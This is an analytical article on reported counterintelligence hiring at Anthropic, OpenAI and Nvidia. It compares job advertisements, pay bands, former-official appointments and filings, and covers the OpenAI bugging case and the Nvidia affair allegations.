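The counts also don't measure the size of the teams. Anthropic's can be roughly estimated, because a company of about 300 people at the start of 2024 can't have had many counterintelligence staff. If a fifth of counterintelligence staff leave each year (an invented figure), about 45 of the 56 hired since then would still be there. Nvidia's can't be estimated this way because it had already been hiring for decades. Its team could be several times larger than its 16 hires, and even larger than Anthropic's.

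A larger team doesn't necessarily protect a company better. Companies can also guard secrets by letting fewer people see them, and some hire investigators only after something has gone wrong. A company with many hires could therefore be well protected, or it could have started late.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Neither Ma nor the later retellings give counts for Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, all of which develop large AI models. Anthropic therefore ranks first only among the three companies compared, and any of the other four might have hired more.

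Counts would be comparable only if they came from the same Revelio extract and used the same definition of counterintelligence and the same closing date. Even then, larger companies such as Google and Microsoft would be hard to compare, because they have long employed threat-intelligence teams that protect customers as well as the company. Google also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for other organisations, so a loose definition could include many Google employees who do not work on protecting its AI models.

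Dividing by headcount would raise a similar problem. *AI Companies*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, counts only the staff of Google's main AI division where it can. Epoch AI warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison with OpenAI, because many OpenAI employees work in support roles whose counterparts at Google sit outside the AI division. Google's counterintelligence staff, for example, would probably belong to a central security department that also protects the search engine and the cloud business. Dividing their number by the staff of the AI division would make the rate too high, and dividing it by Google's whole workforce would make it too low. Meta and Microsoft would present much the same choice. xAI would be the easiest of the four to compare with Anthropic and OpenAI, because AI is its main business.

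## What the jobs involve and pay

No list of the jobs behind the Revelio counts seems to be public, but the companies' job advertisements show whom they want to hire and what they offer. The work of Nvidia's 16 hires is the hardest to describe, because none of the articles that repeat the figures mentions a specific vacancy there.

### The advertised posts

Ma's example from OpenAI has the broadest duties. OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026), which appeared on a job board in February, describes cases that take months and may involve employees, outside attackers or suppliers. The investigator also looks for unreported threats and examines hardware, software and their suppliers for risks. OpenAI asks for eight years of investigative experience, which needn't be in counterintelligence.

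OpenAI accepts applicants who hold a US security clearance, which is the government's permission to see classified information, or who are willing and eligible to get one. Huxiu wrongly reported that applicants must hold one. People who have never worked for the government can therefore apply for the post, but a government agency or one of its contractors has to sponsor any application for a clearance.

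OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026) was still on a careers site for government workers on May 30, and Ma described the post as open in November. OpenAI may have struggled to fill it or hired several people through the same advertisement. It was already looking for such an investigator in February, months before the arrest of its engineer and the Nvidia affair.

OpenAI asks for the same eight years in a second, narrower post, *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*. The investigator protects unreleased products, prototypes and confidential hardware, and could handle cases involving leaks, stolen prototypes, counterfeit parts, dishonest suppliers or surveillance by rivals. OpenAI is still building this capability, so some of its hiring may come from its move into hardware rather than from greater worry about its models.

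OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* job is more technical. The engineer writes and adjusts the rules that flag suspicious activity by employees, automates parts of investigations and gives investigators evidence. OpenAI asks for five years' experience and is open to mid-level candidates.

Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's investigators is its *Insider Risk Investigator*. The job requires five to eight years in insider risk, corporate investigations or a related field, and three to five years of conducting investigative interviews. The investigator handles cases, trains other staff and makes quick security assessments for the rest of the business.

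Anthropic's *Security Engineer* for threat intelligence needs at least five years of experience studying or hunting hackers, detailed knowledge of particular state or criminal groups, and the ability to write production-quality software. The engineer writes detection rules in YARA for suspicious files, Sigma for suspicious log entries, and Snort and Suricata for suspicious network traffic. The engineer also exchanges information with other companies and with government, and Anthropic wants someone who already has contacts in the field.

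The word "counterintelligence" doesn't appear in that advertisement, and Anthropic describes the team as small. If Revelio counted its members, they are probably only a small part of the 33.

ASML's vacancy is the closest to traditional counterintelligence. The post is in Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC, one of ASML's largest customers, has most of its factories. According to Kumar, ASML wants at least ten years' experience in counterintelligence. Neither Kumar nor Ma reports the pay.

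Huxiu argues that AI companies have to recruit from intelligence services and law enforcement because people can learn the necessary skills almost nowhere else. This is true of ASML's ten years, but much less so of the American posts, because private security firms also track state hackers and many banks and manufacturers investigate their own staff. Anthropic treats experience of counterintelligence investigations as an advantage, not a requirement. Its advertisements also include a standard offer to sponsor visas, so its investigators needn't be US citizens. A few could therefore appear in the visa records that Revelio uses to estimate salaries.

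### One investigation, from alert to police

The advertisements list duties without showing how they fit together, so a hypothetical example may help. Suppose a researcher's account copies several thousand files from internal storage late on a Sunday.

Company computers record every login and every file someone opens. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers these records in one place, where automatic rules can search them. In this case, a rule detects the unusual number of files and raises an alert.

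An investigator then has to decide which alerts deserve attention, and most don't. At a hypothetical error rate of one employee in a thousand each working day, a rule would produce about five false alerts a day at a company with Anthropic's 5,300 employees, or more than 1,300 a year. Thieves are so rare that even a good rule will mostly flag innocent people, which is why OpenAI's engineer has to keep adjusting the rules. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) system saves some time by doing routine steps, such as collecting an account's recent logins. Anthropic also expects its investigators to use Claude to get through the data faster.

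The next step is to compare the download with normal behaviour. UEBA (user and entity behaviour analytics) software learns what each person and machine usually does and flags departures from it. The researcher may never have worked on a Sunday before, or the whole team may do so before a deadline. The software can show that the download was unusual, but someone has to find out whether a new project explains it. OpenAI wants its senior investigator to write complex database queries without help, and those queries would help answer this sort of question.

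The researcher may also have had nothing to do with it. A hacker with a stolen password leaves much the same log entries as the password's owner. If the login came from an unknown device in another country, the case probably belongs with the staff who handle break-ins.

If the researcher does seem responsible, the investigator needs to know where the files went. EDR (endpoint detection and response) software records activity on individual laptops and servers, such as someone plugging in a memory stick. DLP (data loss prevention) software checks for sensitive data leaving the company and can block it. Anthropic would like candidates who have investigated leaks by email, cloud storage and removable media. For its manufacturing post, OpenAI wants someone who can combine digital records with door-access records, visitor logs and shipping records.

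The investigator also has to consider whether someone persuaded the researcher to take the files. Anthropic's investigators could search public sources such as social media and company registers for a new acquaintance, or for a firm that recently offered the researcher consulting work. A threat-intelligence engineer could check whether the files went to a server that a known state group uses. Either link would turn a theft case into a counterintelligence case, and a background in an intelligence service probably helps most in looking for such links.

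Investigators tend to interview the suspect late, because someone who knows about an investigation can delete files or warn a contact. They should have secured the records by then. OpenAI asks for someone who can preserve evidence as well as collect it, since a court may want proof that nobody altered it. Both companies expect investigators to work closely with company lawyers, who advise them on what they may search, and with personnel staff, who handle any suspension or dismissal.

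A company can dismiss the researcher, but it can't search a home or arrest anyone. It can refer a suspected crime to the police or the FBI. OpenAI mentions work with law enforcement "when necessary", while Anthropic doesn't mention it. Many cases presumably end much earlier, with an innocent explanation or a warning about careless handling of files. Whatever the outcome, the investigator writes up the findings, and the engineers may change the rules or restrict access to the store.

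### Similar jobs with other purposes

Several other jobs at the same companies would be hard to classify in a count of counterintelligence hires. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* belongs to a team that pursues both people who try to break into OpenAI's systems and people who misuse its models. A count that excludes staff who police misuse could include only part of this job. A copy of the listing on another job board, OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator*, lists pay of $234,000 to $385,000, which is well within the reported range.

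The title of OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (National Security)* (2026) suggests work on dangerous uses of the company's models. The post is in the "Intelligence & Investigations" department and pays $230,400 to $425,000, with the same minimum as the senior global security investigator post. A classifier that relied on title, department and salary could easily mistake the abuse investigator post for a counterintelligence job.

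By contrast, OpenAI's *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* studies physical threats to staff, executives and buildings. The job could suit an intelligence officer, but it has little to do with spies. Anthropic has also advertised for a protective intelligence analyst, at $175,000 to $220,000.

### What "$200,000 to $500,000" means

The table compares the five posts above that are closest to counterintelligence and for which the pay is known.

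| Post | Years of experience | Advertised salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, senior global security investigator | 8 or more | $230,400 to $500,000 | $365,200 |
| OpenAI, secure manufacturing and stealth investigator | 8 or more | $288,000 to $425,000 | $356,500 |
| OpenAI, insider-threat engineer | 5 or more | $266,000 to $385,000 | $325,500 |
| Anthropic, threat-intelligence engineer | 5 or more | $320,000 to $405,000 | $362,500 |
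| Anthropic, insider-risk investigator | 5 to 8 | $245,000 to $305,000 | $275,000 |

Ma doesn't say whether the range of $200,000 to $500,000 is base salary or total compensation. It is very probably base salary, because all five bands fit inside it and the two companies' bands leave out shares. On its careers page, OpenAI describes the engineer's band as base pay, with "generous equity" and, for eligible staff, bonuses on top. Anthropic calls the band for a comparable security post "base compensation" and also offers equity on top. California, New York and Washington State, where most of these jobs are, require employers to advertise a salary range but not to put a value on shares, so base salary is also the easiest figure for outsiders to find.

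It is harder to tell whether the range comes from advertisements or from Revelio's salary model. Its top, $500,000, matches the top of the band for OpenAI's senior investigator, which suggests advertisements, but someone summarising estimates might also have rounded to that figure. The range starts lower than any of the five bands, which all begin at $230,000 or more, so it may include more junior posts, or Revelio or Reuters may have rounded down.

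Since the range probably excludes shares, many of these people earn more than it suggests. An investigator with a salary of $300,000 and shares worth another $200,000 a year would have a total compensation of $500,000 without being near the top of OpenAI's senior band. (These amounts are invented, because neither company publishes the size of its share grants for such posts.)

### Why $500,000 is not typical pay

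A pay band is the range an employer is prepared to pay, and most people receive less than the maximum. OpenAI says its offers depend on location, knowledge, skills and experience, so the maximum would normally go to an exceptional candidate in an expensive city. Only one of the five bands goes above $425,000, and the midpoints range from $275,000 to about $365,000.

The OpenAI band that reaches $500,000 is also unusually wide, with a maximum more than twice its minimum. According to the job board, it combines "multiple ranges". Another listing of OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator*, which was due to expire in late May, gives $383,000 to $500,000 for San Francisco. Salaries may be lower in the other cities, but these are Seattle, New York and Washington, which are also expensive, so location alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than $150,000 between the two minimums. OpenAI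 may also have separate ranges for different levels of seniority, or it may have raised the minimum between the two listings.

If the San Francisco band applies to most people in this post, a typical salary would be around $440,000, and the "$500,000" in Fortune's headline would only slightly exaggerate their pay. That figure would still be wrong for most of the people in the Revelio counts. Anthropic made 33 of the three companies' 71 hires in 2026, and neither of its bands goes above $405,000. Except perhaps for a few managers, its counterintelligence staff probably earn base salaries well below $500,000.

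Anthropic's pay bands are also narrower. The top of its band for insider-risk investigators is 24% above the bottom, so an outsider can guess an investigator's salary to within about $30,000, while a guess for OpenAI's senior investigator could be wrong by $135,000.

### How pay has changed since 2024

Huxiu reports that in early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. The senior investigator's pay band has a maximum 82% higher and a midpoint 76% higher. Huxiu interprets the change of post as a sign that ordinary investigators are no longer enough for OpenAI.

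The rise in pay is mostly uninformative because the two jobs are different. Even in 2024, someone with eight years' experience would have earned more than someone with three. The work has also become broader. OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator*, another early version of the post, mainly responded to unusual activity and encouraged good security habits. The senior investigator also looks for undiscovered threats, examines suppliers and needs specialist knowledge of hostile states. Part of the 76% rise reflects these extra demands, but the two advertisements can't show how much.

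Between asking for three years' experience and asking for eight, OpenAI asked for at least five in its *Insider Risk Investigator* listing, apparently from around January 2025. The company now also accepts mid-level candidates with five years' experience as insider-threat engineers, so it hasn't given up on less senior people, although Huxiu implies that it has.

Anthropic provides a better comparison because it has advertised the same job, *Insider Risk Investigator*, twice. In the earlier advertisement, apparently from early 2025, it offered $220,000 to $275,000 and asked for at least eight years' experience. In the newer one, it offers $245,000 to $305,000 and asks for five to eight years. The midpoint of the salary range has risen by 11%, and the minimum experience has fallen by three years.

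Anthropic now offers more money for less experience, which suggests that pay for such investigators has risen by more than 11%. The increase is still far below 76%. Anthropic may have raised pay for all its staff over the same period, in which case even the 11% isn't specific to insider risk. The lower experience requirement fits the reported shortage of candidates, but a company that already has senior investigators may also want less senior ones to work under them.

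One of OpenAI's early advertisements, for a *Technical Insider Risk Investigator* in 2024, linked the post to the company's commitment to the White House. That commitment, unrelated to any recent spying case, dates from July 2023, when OpenAI, Anthropic and five other companies promised the US government that they would invest in protection against insider threats, particularly to guard unreleased model weights.

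### Engineers' pay at the same companies

Counterintelligence work doesn't seem to pay more than other security work at Anthropic. Its threat-intelligence engineers get $320,000 to $405,000, and it advertised a more general security engineering post at $300,000 to $405,000. Insider-risk investigators, whose work is closer to counterintelligence, get less, evidently because Anthropic pays more for the ability to write software than for the ability to conduct difficult interviews. The lowest salary for a threat-intelligence engineer is $15,000 above the highest for an investigator, even though Anthropic asks investigators for at least as many years of experience.

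The pattern at OpenAI is less clear. Its *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses and earns $364,500 to $490,000. The midpoint is about $427,000, well above the senior investigator's $365,200. But if the San Francisco band applies to the investigator, the two jobs pay about the same.

AI companies pay sums like $300,000 to security staff in general, so offering that much to a former detective doesn't by itself show that they are desperate for counterintelligence staff. One of Anthropic's sales jobs, for an account executive who sells to cybersecurity firms, offers $360,000 to $435,000 including commission, far more than an insider-risk investigator's salary.

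Pay also differs between AI companies. The job board that carried OpenAI's advertisement also listed two jobs at xAI: a senior security analyst at $140,000 to $180,000, and an engineer who detects and responds to attacks at $200,000 to $340,000. The engineer's range is lower than the $300,000 to $405,000 that Anthropic offered for similar work, and the analyst's is entirely below the range reported for counterintelligence. The counterintelligence range may therefore not apply to the same work at AI companies other than the three in the story.

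### Government pay

Somebody who leaves government for one of these jobs gets a large raise. The US government pays most of its investigators and intelligence staff on the General Schedule, a common pay scale capped at $195,200 in 2025. Even the bottom of the range reported for AI companies is higher than that.

FBI agents are on the same scale and usually rise to grade 13 without becoming supervisors. In Washington, that grade paid about $121,000 to $157,000 in 2025. Agents get another 25% for being available outside normal hours, which brings the lower figure to about $151,000. Anthropic's current salary band for insider-risk investigators starts at $245,000, about 60% more than that, before any shares. Federal raises in 2026 were too small to change the gap much.

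Comparing salaries alone somewhat overstates the difference, because federal staff also earn a good pension. But the pension can also make it easier to leave. An FBI agent with 20 years' service can retire at 50 and must normally retire by 57, so an experienced agent can draw a pension and a company salary at the same time.

None of this shows what former officers at AI companies earn. Someone with a long career in counterintelligence but little technical experience might start near the bottom of a pay band, or might not qualify for the engineering jobs. The range also includes the pay of engineers who never worked for the government.

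### Heads of security

Huxiu puts pay for heads of security at $1 million to $4 million, without naming a source. These figures include shares, so they can't be compared directly with an investigator's base salary. They also appear to describe large companies in general, not just AI developers.

Shares can make up most of such a package. In an invented example, a head of security gets a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $2.4 million, which the company hands over in equal parts across four years. The yearly total is $1 million, of which only 40% is salary. If the share price doubles, the total rises to $1.6 million a year. Pay at this level depends heavily on the company's share price and rather little on the job market for counterintelligence staff.

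A head of security also does a different job, running a department and its budget and often overseeing computer security, buildings and bodyguards. A company normally has only one, so people in that role could account for very few of the 71 hires, if any.

### The salaries in rupees

Indian readers have seen the same salaries given in crores of rupees (a crore is ten million). Kumar's range of 1.8 to 4.5 crore is based on a rate of 90 rupees to the dollar. The headline's five crore would require a rate of 100, so it is probably the upper figure rounded up.

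Another version gives the range as 2 to 4.7 crore rupees, though where it first appeared is unclear. The upper figure implies a rate of 94 rupees to the dollar. At that rate, $200,000 is 1.88 crore, which must have been rounded to 2. The two versions differ only in exchange rate and rounding, so the higher one is not evidence of higher pay.

Both figures are converted from American salaries and are not offers in India. OpenAI and Anthropic advertise this kind of work in American cities or remotely within the United States, and ASML's post is in Taiwan. An investigator earning the equivalent of 2 crore in San Francisco also pays San Francisco rents, so the salary buys far less than 2 crore would in Hyderabad.

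## Appointments, company filings and interviews

Appointment announcements, regulatory filings and interviews with security specialists don't depend on career profiles, so they can help show whether the companies hired the kind of people Revelio Labs counted, although they weren't published to count staff.

### Named appointments

The table lists the former officials whom the news coverage names at OpenAI and Anthropic. It names none at Nvidia.

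| Person | Former post | Present role | Appointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director, National Security Agency | OpenAI, board member | 2024 |
| David Cohen | Deputy director, CIA (twice) | Anthropic, advisory council | 2025 |
| Dave Luber | Head of cybersecurity, National Security Agency | Anthropic, advisory council | 2025 |
| Roy Blunt | US senator | Anthropic, advisory council | 2025 |
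| Aristedes Mahairas | FBI, nearly 24 years | OpenAI, global head of corporate security | August 2025 |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the US Army | OpenAI, senior counsellor for national security modernisation | November 2026 |

Directors and outside advisers are not employees, so Nakasone and the three council members should not be in the counts. Revelio could have counted an adviser by mistake, because advisers may list Anthropic as an employer on their public profiles. If it counted all three council members, Anthropic's real total for 2025 was 11 instead of 14, and the rise to 33 was steeper than reported.

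Mahairas is the only person in the table who clearly has a job protecting one of the companies. He could be one of OpenAI's nine hires in 2025, though a narrow definition might leave out a manager responsible for corporate security in general. The published counts total 103 hires at the three companies since 2024, and he is apparently the only one outsiders could identify by name.

His appointment may also help explain why OpenAI's hiring rose from 9 to 22. A new head of security often builds a new team, and OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator six months after he started.

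Driscoll advises OpenAI's leaders and partners on how governments and armed forces can use AI, according to Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role* (2026). He also helps OpenAI's own teams understand what security institutions need, and suggests policy changes that would make new uses possible. Although his title sounds like a security job, none of this work protects OpenAI from spies. He isn't directly selling OpenAI's products either, but his work could well enlarge the market for them.

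Other recruits from government do work even less related to spying. In 2026 Anthropic appointed at least two former officials of the Trump administration, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. One joined the board and the other leads the company's strategy for computing power. Intelligence Online adds that senior intelligence veterans can reassure the administration and help win contracts.

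ASML appointed Sebastian Reyn in 2024, but there is no published Revelio count for ASML with which to compare the appointment.

### Company filings and statements

Anthropic warned investors about spying in the filing it made before selling shares to the public in November. In a passage Constantin quotes, the company says it has been, and expects to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warns in the filing that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join.

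The first of these warnings is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened, and a company that misstates facts to investors can face lawsuits. The second describes only what could happen, and companies tend to list many such possibilities because investors may also sue over a danger that a filing left out. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company's 90-page list includes an "existential risk to humanity" from its products. In a list that long, a warning about pressure on staff doesn't show how worried Anthropic is about it. The cover page of Anthropic's filing also states that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate, so investors have to rely on the company's own account.

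An applicant may use a false identity for reasons other than spying. North Korean IT workers, for example, have used false identities to get remote jobs at American companies, often mainly to earn money for their government. Constantin doesn't report how many such applicants Anthropic found, who sent them or whether any were hired.

Generative AI has made this kind of deception easier because it can forge documents, write applications and supply answers during a live remote interview. A small group can therefore pose as many candidates, as TechRadar's *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline* explains. False applicants are also hard to catch once hired, because monitoring software has no honest past behaviour to compare them with. Catching them before they join is therefore important, but the people who screen applicants may work in recruitment or personnel.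 If so, the Revelio counts probably leave them out.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls who has access to what and monitors insider risk. OpenAI told the newspaper that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Almost any company with valuable secrets could say much the same, and neither statement, as Constantin relays it, includes a number of staff. The lack of numbers doesn't count against the Revelio figures, because a company has good reason to hide the size of its counterintelligence staff from foreign intelligence services.

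The available figure for Nvidia is the nearly $4 million it spent on protecting Jensen Huang in its 2026 financial year, according to Huxiu. That year ended in January, months before the allegations about his affair became public. At salaries of $200,000 to $500,000, Nvidia's 16 new counterintelligence staff may cost between $3.2 million and $8 million a year, which is from about as much as Huang's protection to twice as much. But the $4 million is not evidence that Nvidia hired them, because it paid for Huang's physical safety.

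### Recruits from US intelligence

The best independent support for the counts comes from the Financial Times. On November 24, its reporters Patrick McGee and Rafe Rosner-Uddin wrote that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring the company's own staff. Constantin notes that the newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. Both sources are anonymous, but their accounts don't depend on LinkedIn.

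Unlike the counts, the report connects former intelligence staff at Anthropic with a particular kind of work. This lends some support to Fortune's headline about "former spooks", though not to the $500,000. However, some of the 18 organisations in the US intelligence community mainly operate satellites or intercept communications, so a recruit from one of them may never have worked in counterintelligence. The phrase "hired from the CIA" also doesn't specify how many people were hired.

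The Financial Times also describes changes to the companies' buildings. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of its offices, and it keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones, with different access rules. Meta, which isn't in the Revelio comparison, keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

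These measures make spying harder without adding to a count of counterintelligence hires, and so do outside consultants. McEvoy's *Why Data Centers Want James Bond–Style Security Consultants* describes a small group of specialist firms that data centres hire to secure their sites. An AI company that rents computing power from such a data centre benefits from security staff employed by the consultants. The Revelio counts therefore probably understate how much work goes into protecting the three companies, even if they are right about hires.

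What Anthropic and OpenAI have spent so far doesn't seem to be enough to keep out a determined state. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* relays a second Financial Times report, from early December, about security reviews of both companies. The reviews put them at or just below level three on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level three is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, while protection against leading state hackers begins at level four. The scale covers far more than the work of investigators, so the ratings don't show how good the new hires are.

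### What security specialists say

Christopher Falkenberg, a consultant and president of Insite Risk Management, told Reuters that demand exceeds supply and that "very sophisticated people out of government" were now thinking about AI companies' security. His comments agree with the direction of the Revelio figures, but he made them for the same Reuters article that published the figures and may have seen the figures first.

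Several other specialists care less about how many people a company hires than about whether its leaders listen to them. Aernout Reijmer, a former head of security at ASML, says that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk that a spy will get close to an executive. When someone raises the subject, he says, people hear the James Bond theme in their heads. The 90% is presumably an impression from his career, since Huxiu mentions no survey. Huxiu also quotes a recruiter of security staff as saying that security teams have no veto and executives do as they like. Huxiu misreported Falkenberg, so the exact wording of Reijmer's and the recruiter's remarks is uncertain.

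Eric O'Neill, the former FBI operative, made a similar point to Fortune. Ma quotes him as saying that by the time a security specialist raises concerns about a new acquaintance, the executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen". O'Neill wants companies to teach executives the warning signs, such as a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business or requests to meet influential colleagues. He also wants colleagues to have a way to step in when an executive won't listen. Bosch (2026) consulted Greg Rinckey, a former US Army intelligence officer, for *The Executive Blind Spot in Corporate Counterintelligence*, an article on the same weakness.

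If they are right, a company could hire 16 or 33 capable investigators and still be vulnerable through its top executives. An investigator who can search an engineer's file downloads may have no authority to ask about the chief executive's private life. Outsiders would learn more from knowing whom the security team reports to, and whether it can take a concern directly to the board, than from a count of recent hires.

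Michael Evanoff, a former assistant secretary of state who is now chief security officer at the security company Verkada, recommends much stricter checks on ordinary staff. For companies whose work affects national security, he suggests checking applicants' backgrounds, social contacts, finances and social media, with lie-detector tests where necessary. He would also repeat the financial checks after people join. Most private American employers can't copy the government's use of lie-detector tests on applicants, because a 1988 federal law forbids it.

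Many of the people who describe the danger also earn money from it. Falkenberg's consultancy advises clients on security, Verkada sells cameras and door-access systems, and recruiters usually earn a fee when a client hires someone. Constantin quotes the chief executive of Strider, which sells companies information about espionage risks, as saying that spies target Big Tech "in the same way" as countries. In a leaflet for leaders of AI companies, Strider (2026) warns that manipulated supply chains can endanger "even the most advanced AI programs". The AI companies have an interest too, because a firm whose secrets are of national importance can more easily ask the government for help.

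They may all still be right, but their general warnings deserve less weight than remarks that could lose the speaker business. The recruiter's comment is such a remark, because a client who believes that security staff can't overrule an executive has less reason to pay for them.

*Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they help businesses protect themselves against spies, but that some executives describe the help as one-sided. The executives probably mean that companies give the government more information than they get back. That would give companies a reason to employ former officials, who know how the agencies work and whom to call.

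### The supply of former officials

A shortage of experienced people is a little surprising, because the US government has recently dismissed so many. DiMolfetta writes in *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* that a year of federal layoffs put thousands of government employees and contractors out of work, and that many of the job seekers come from specialised national security fields.

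The three companies made only 71 counterintelligence hires in 2026, so even a small part of this group could have filled the posts. Suppose that 5,000 people with national security experience lost their jobs and 2% of them had worked in counterintelligence. That would be 100 candidates. (Both numbers are invented, and neither DiMolfetta nor the other coverage says how many of the people who left had done this work.)

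Falkenberg could still be right, because he spoke of people with "relevant experience". A former officer who is good at interviews may not be able to search a database or understand how researchers share model files, and may not want to move to San Francisco. Banks, defence contractors and other technology companies want the same people. OpenAI's long-open vacancy for a senior investigator is consistent with a shortage, but a severe shortage would normally have raised Anthropic's advertised pay for insider-risk investigators by more than 11%. The most likely explanation is that former officials are easy to find, but few of them also have the technical skills.

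Foreign intelligence services are interested in the same people. DiMolfetta says China poses as consulting firms, research groups and recruiters, and contacts them by email or on job platforms. FedAgent's *Worries Grow that Laid Off Feds are Prime Targets to Become Spies* cites a Reuters report on a network of shell companies, owned by a Chinese technology firm, that tried to recruit dismissed federal employees. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, linked some of the shell companies' advertisements to a wider network of fake consultancies and headhunters that sought AI researchers as well as former officials.

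An AI company that hires former officials to catch spies therefore has to consider whether a foreign intelligence service approached them first. The layoffs also add to the new staff's work, because an unknown recruiter's message to a former analyst or one of the company's researchers may now be an attempt at espionage.

### How far this evidence supports the counts

The Financial Times report supports the basic claim that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people to guard against spying, some of them from intelligence services. The timing also roughly fits. OpenAI appointed its head of corporate security and Anthropic set up its advisory council in 2025, so both were paying attention to the subject before their hiring rose in 2026.

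Nvidia's figure has much less support. The coverage names no former official who joined the company to protect it, and Constantin's account of the Financial Times report mentions no recruits at Nvidia. There seems to be no public evidence for any of the 16 hires apart from Revelio's data.

The appointments, the filing and the interviews don't show how many people the three companies hired in any year, how large their teams are or which company hired most. They would be consistent with Anthropic having made 15 counterintelligence hires in 2026, or 60. Future filings may not help either, because US rules require a listed company to report how many people it employs, but not how many of them work in security.

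## Spying cases and other reasons for the hiring

News coverage linked the hiring to two spying cases, one at OpenAI and one at Nvidia. Both became public in October 2026, too late to explain more than a few of that year's hires. Older cases and the companies' general growth probably explain more of the hiring. The companies may also have hired some of these people to deal with protesters, leaks or government contracts.

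### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, worked at OpenAI as an AI engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. They say security cameras filmed him planting it on October 5, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The FBI arrested him four days later. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12.

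The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the device plugged into a USB port on the television, ran for several days and encrypted its recordings. Prosecutors say Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder that would start when somebody spoke and let him listen live.

The alleged recording began before October. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations from September 2026 or earlier, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. At least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government, and many may contain trade secrets. IANS mentions hundreds of audio files on his computer. The counts may differ because some meetings produced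 several files.

Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, a much narrower charge than "spying" suggests. He pleaded not guilty in November. Prosecutors haven't charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and his lawyer says they have admitted finding no new evidence of either. The judge, Alex Tse, said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," and on November 24 he agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond.

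Prosecutors point to his ties to Saudi Arabia. He exchanged messages about AI projects there with a member of the royal family, who told him in May that the country needed him more than the United States did. That could just as easily be an attempt to recruit an engineer as a spy. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount, which was one reason Tse had at first kept him in jail.

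Alfozan now has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. His trial is due to start in January, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). Prosecutors have asked the court to send him back to jail, and the hearing on that request was due on December 3.

### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

In testimony transcribed in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* by Decoding Fox News (2026), Jensen Huang said he met Alice Huang at the end of 2023, at a dinner in Southeast Asia that Nvidia gave for new cloud customers. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. He said their affair lasted from late 2024 to late 2025 or early 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

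The suspicion that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence rests on secret US reports, which anonymous sources have described to journalists. The New York Times gave the fullest account in an article that also appeared in The Straits Times as *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026). Its sources say that an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, had contact with her between spring 2025 and autumn 2026, and that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the ministry. Sources told ABC News much the same about her contacts, but its article *Woman at center of Nvidia scandal* (2026) adds that it isn't clear whether she passed on any inside information.

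US officials are investigating whether she and Kang helped smuggle Nvidia's chips to China in breach of export controls, so she may not have been after secrets. If smuggling was the purpose, the case is mainly about checking customers, which is a job for export-compliance staff rather than counterintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego raised another possibility, that a spy might try to influence someone instead of collecting information. Jensen Huang was arguing for looser chip export controls in May 2025, during the affair, though Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to want them anyway.

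China's foreign ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Jensen Huang told House committee leaders in writing on December 1 that he didn't believe Alice Huang was a spy. Two days later, he testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he never gave her confidential information. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In November, Nvidia's board was looking into whether the affair had compromised any secrets (Revell, 2026, *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns*).

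Several spying and hacking cases at AI companies came before the November 2026 figures. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China. That July, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology. In November 2025, Anthropic said a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations. These cases may have contributed to the hiring, but they don't establish why any of the companies hired counterintelligence staff.

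### When the cases became public

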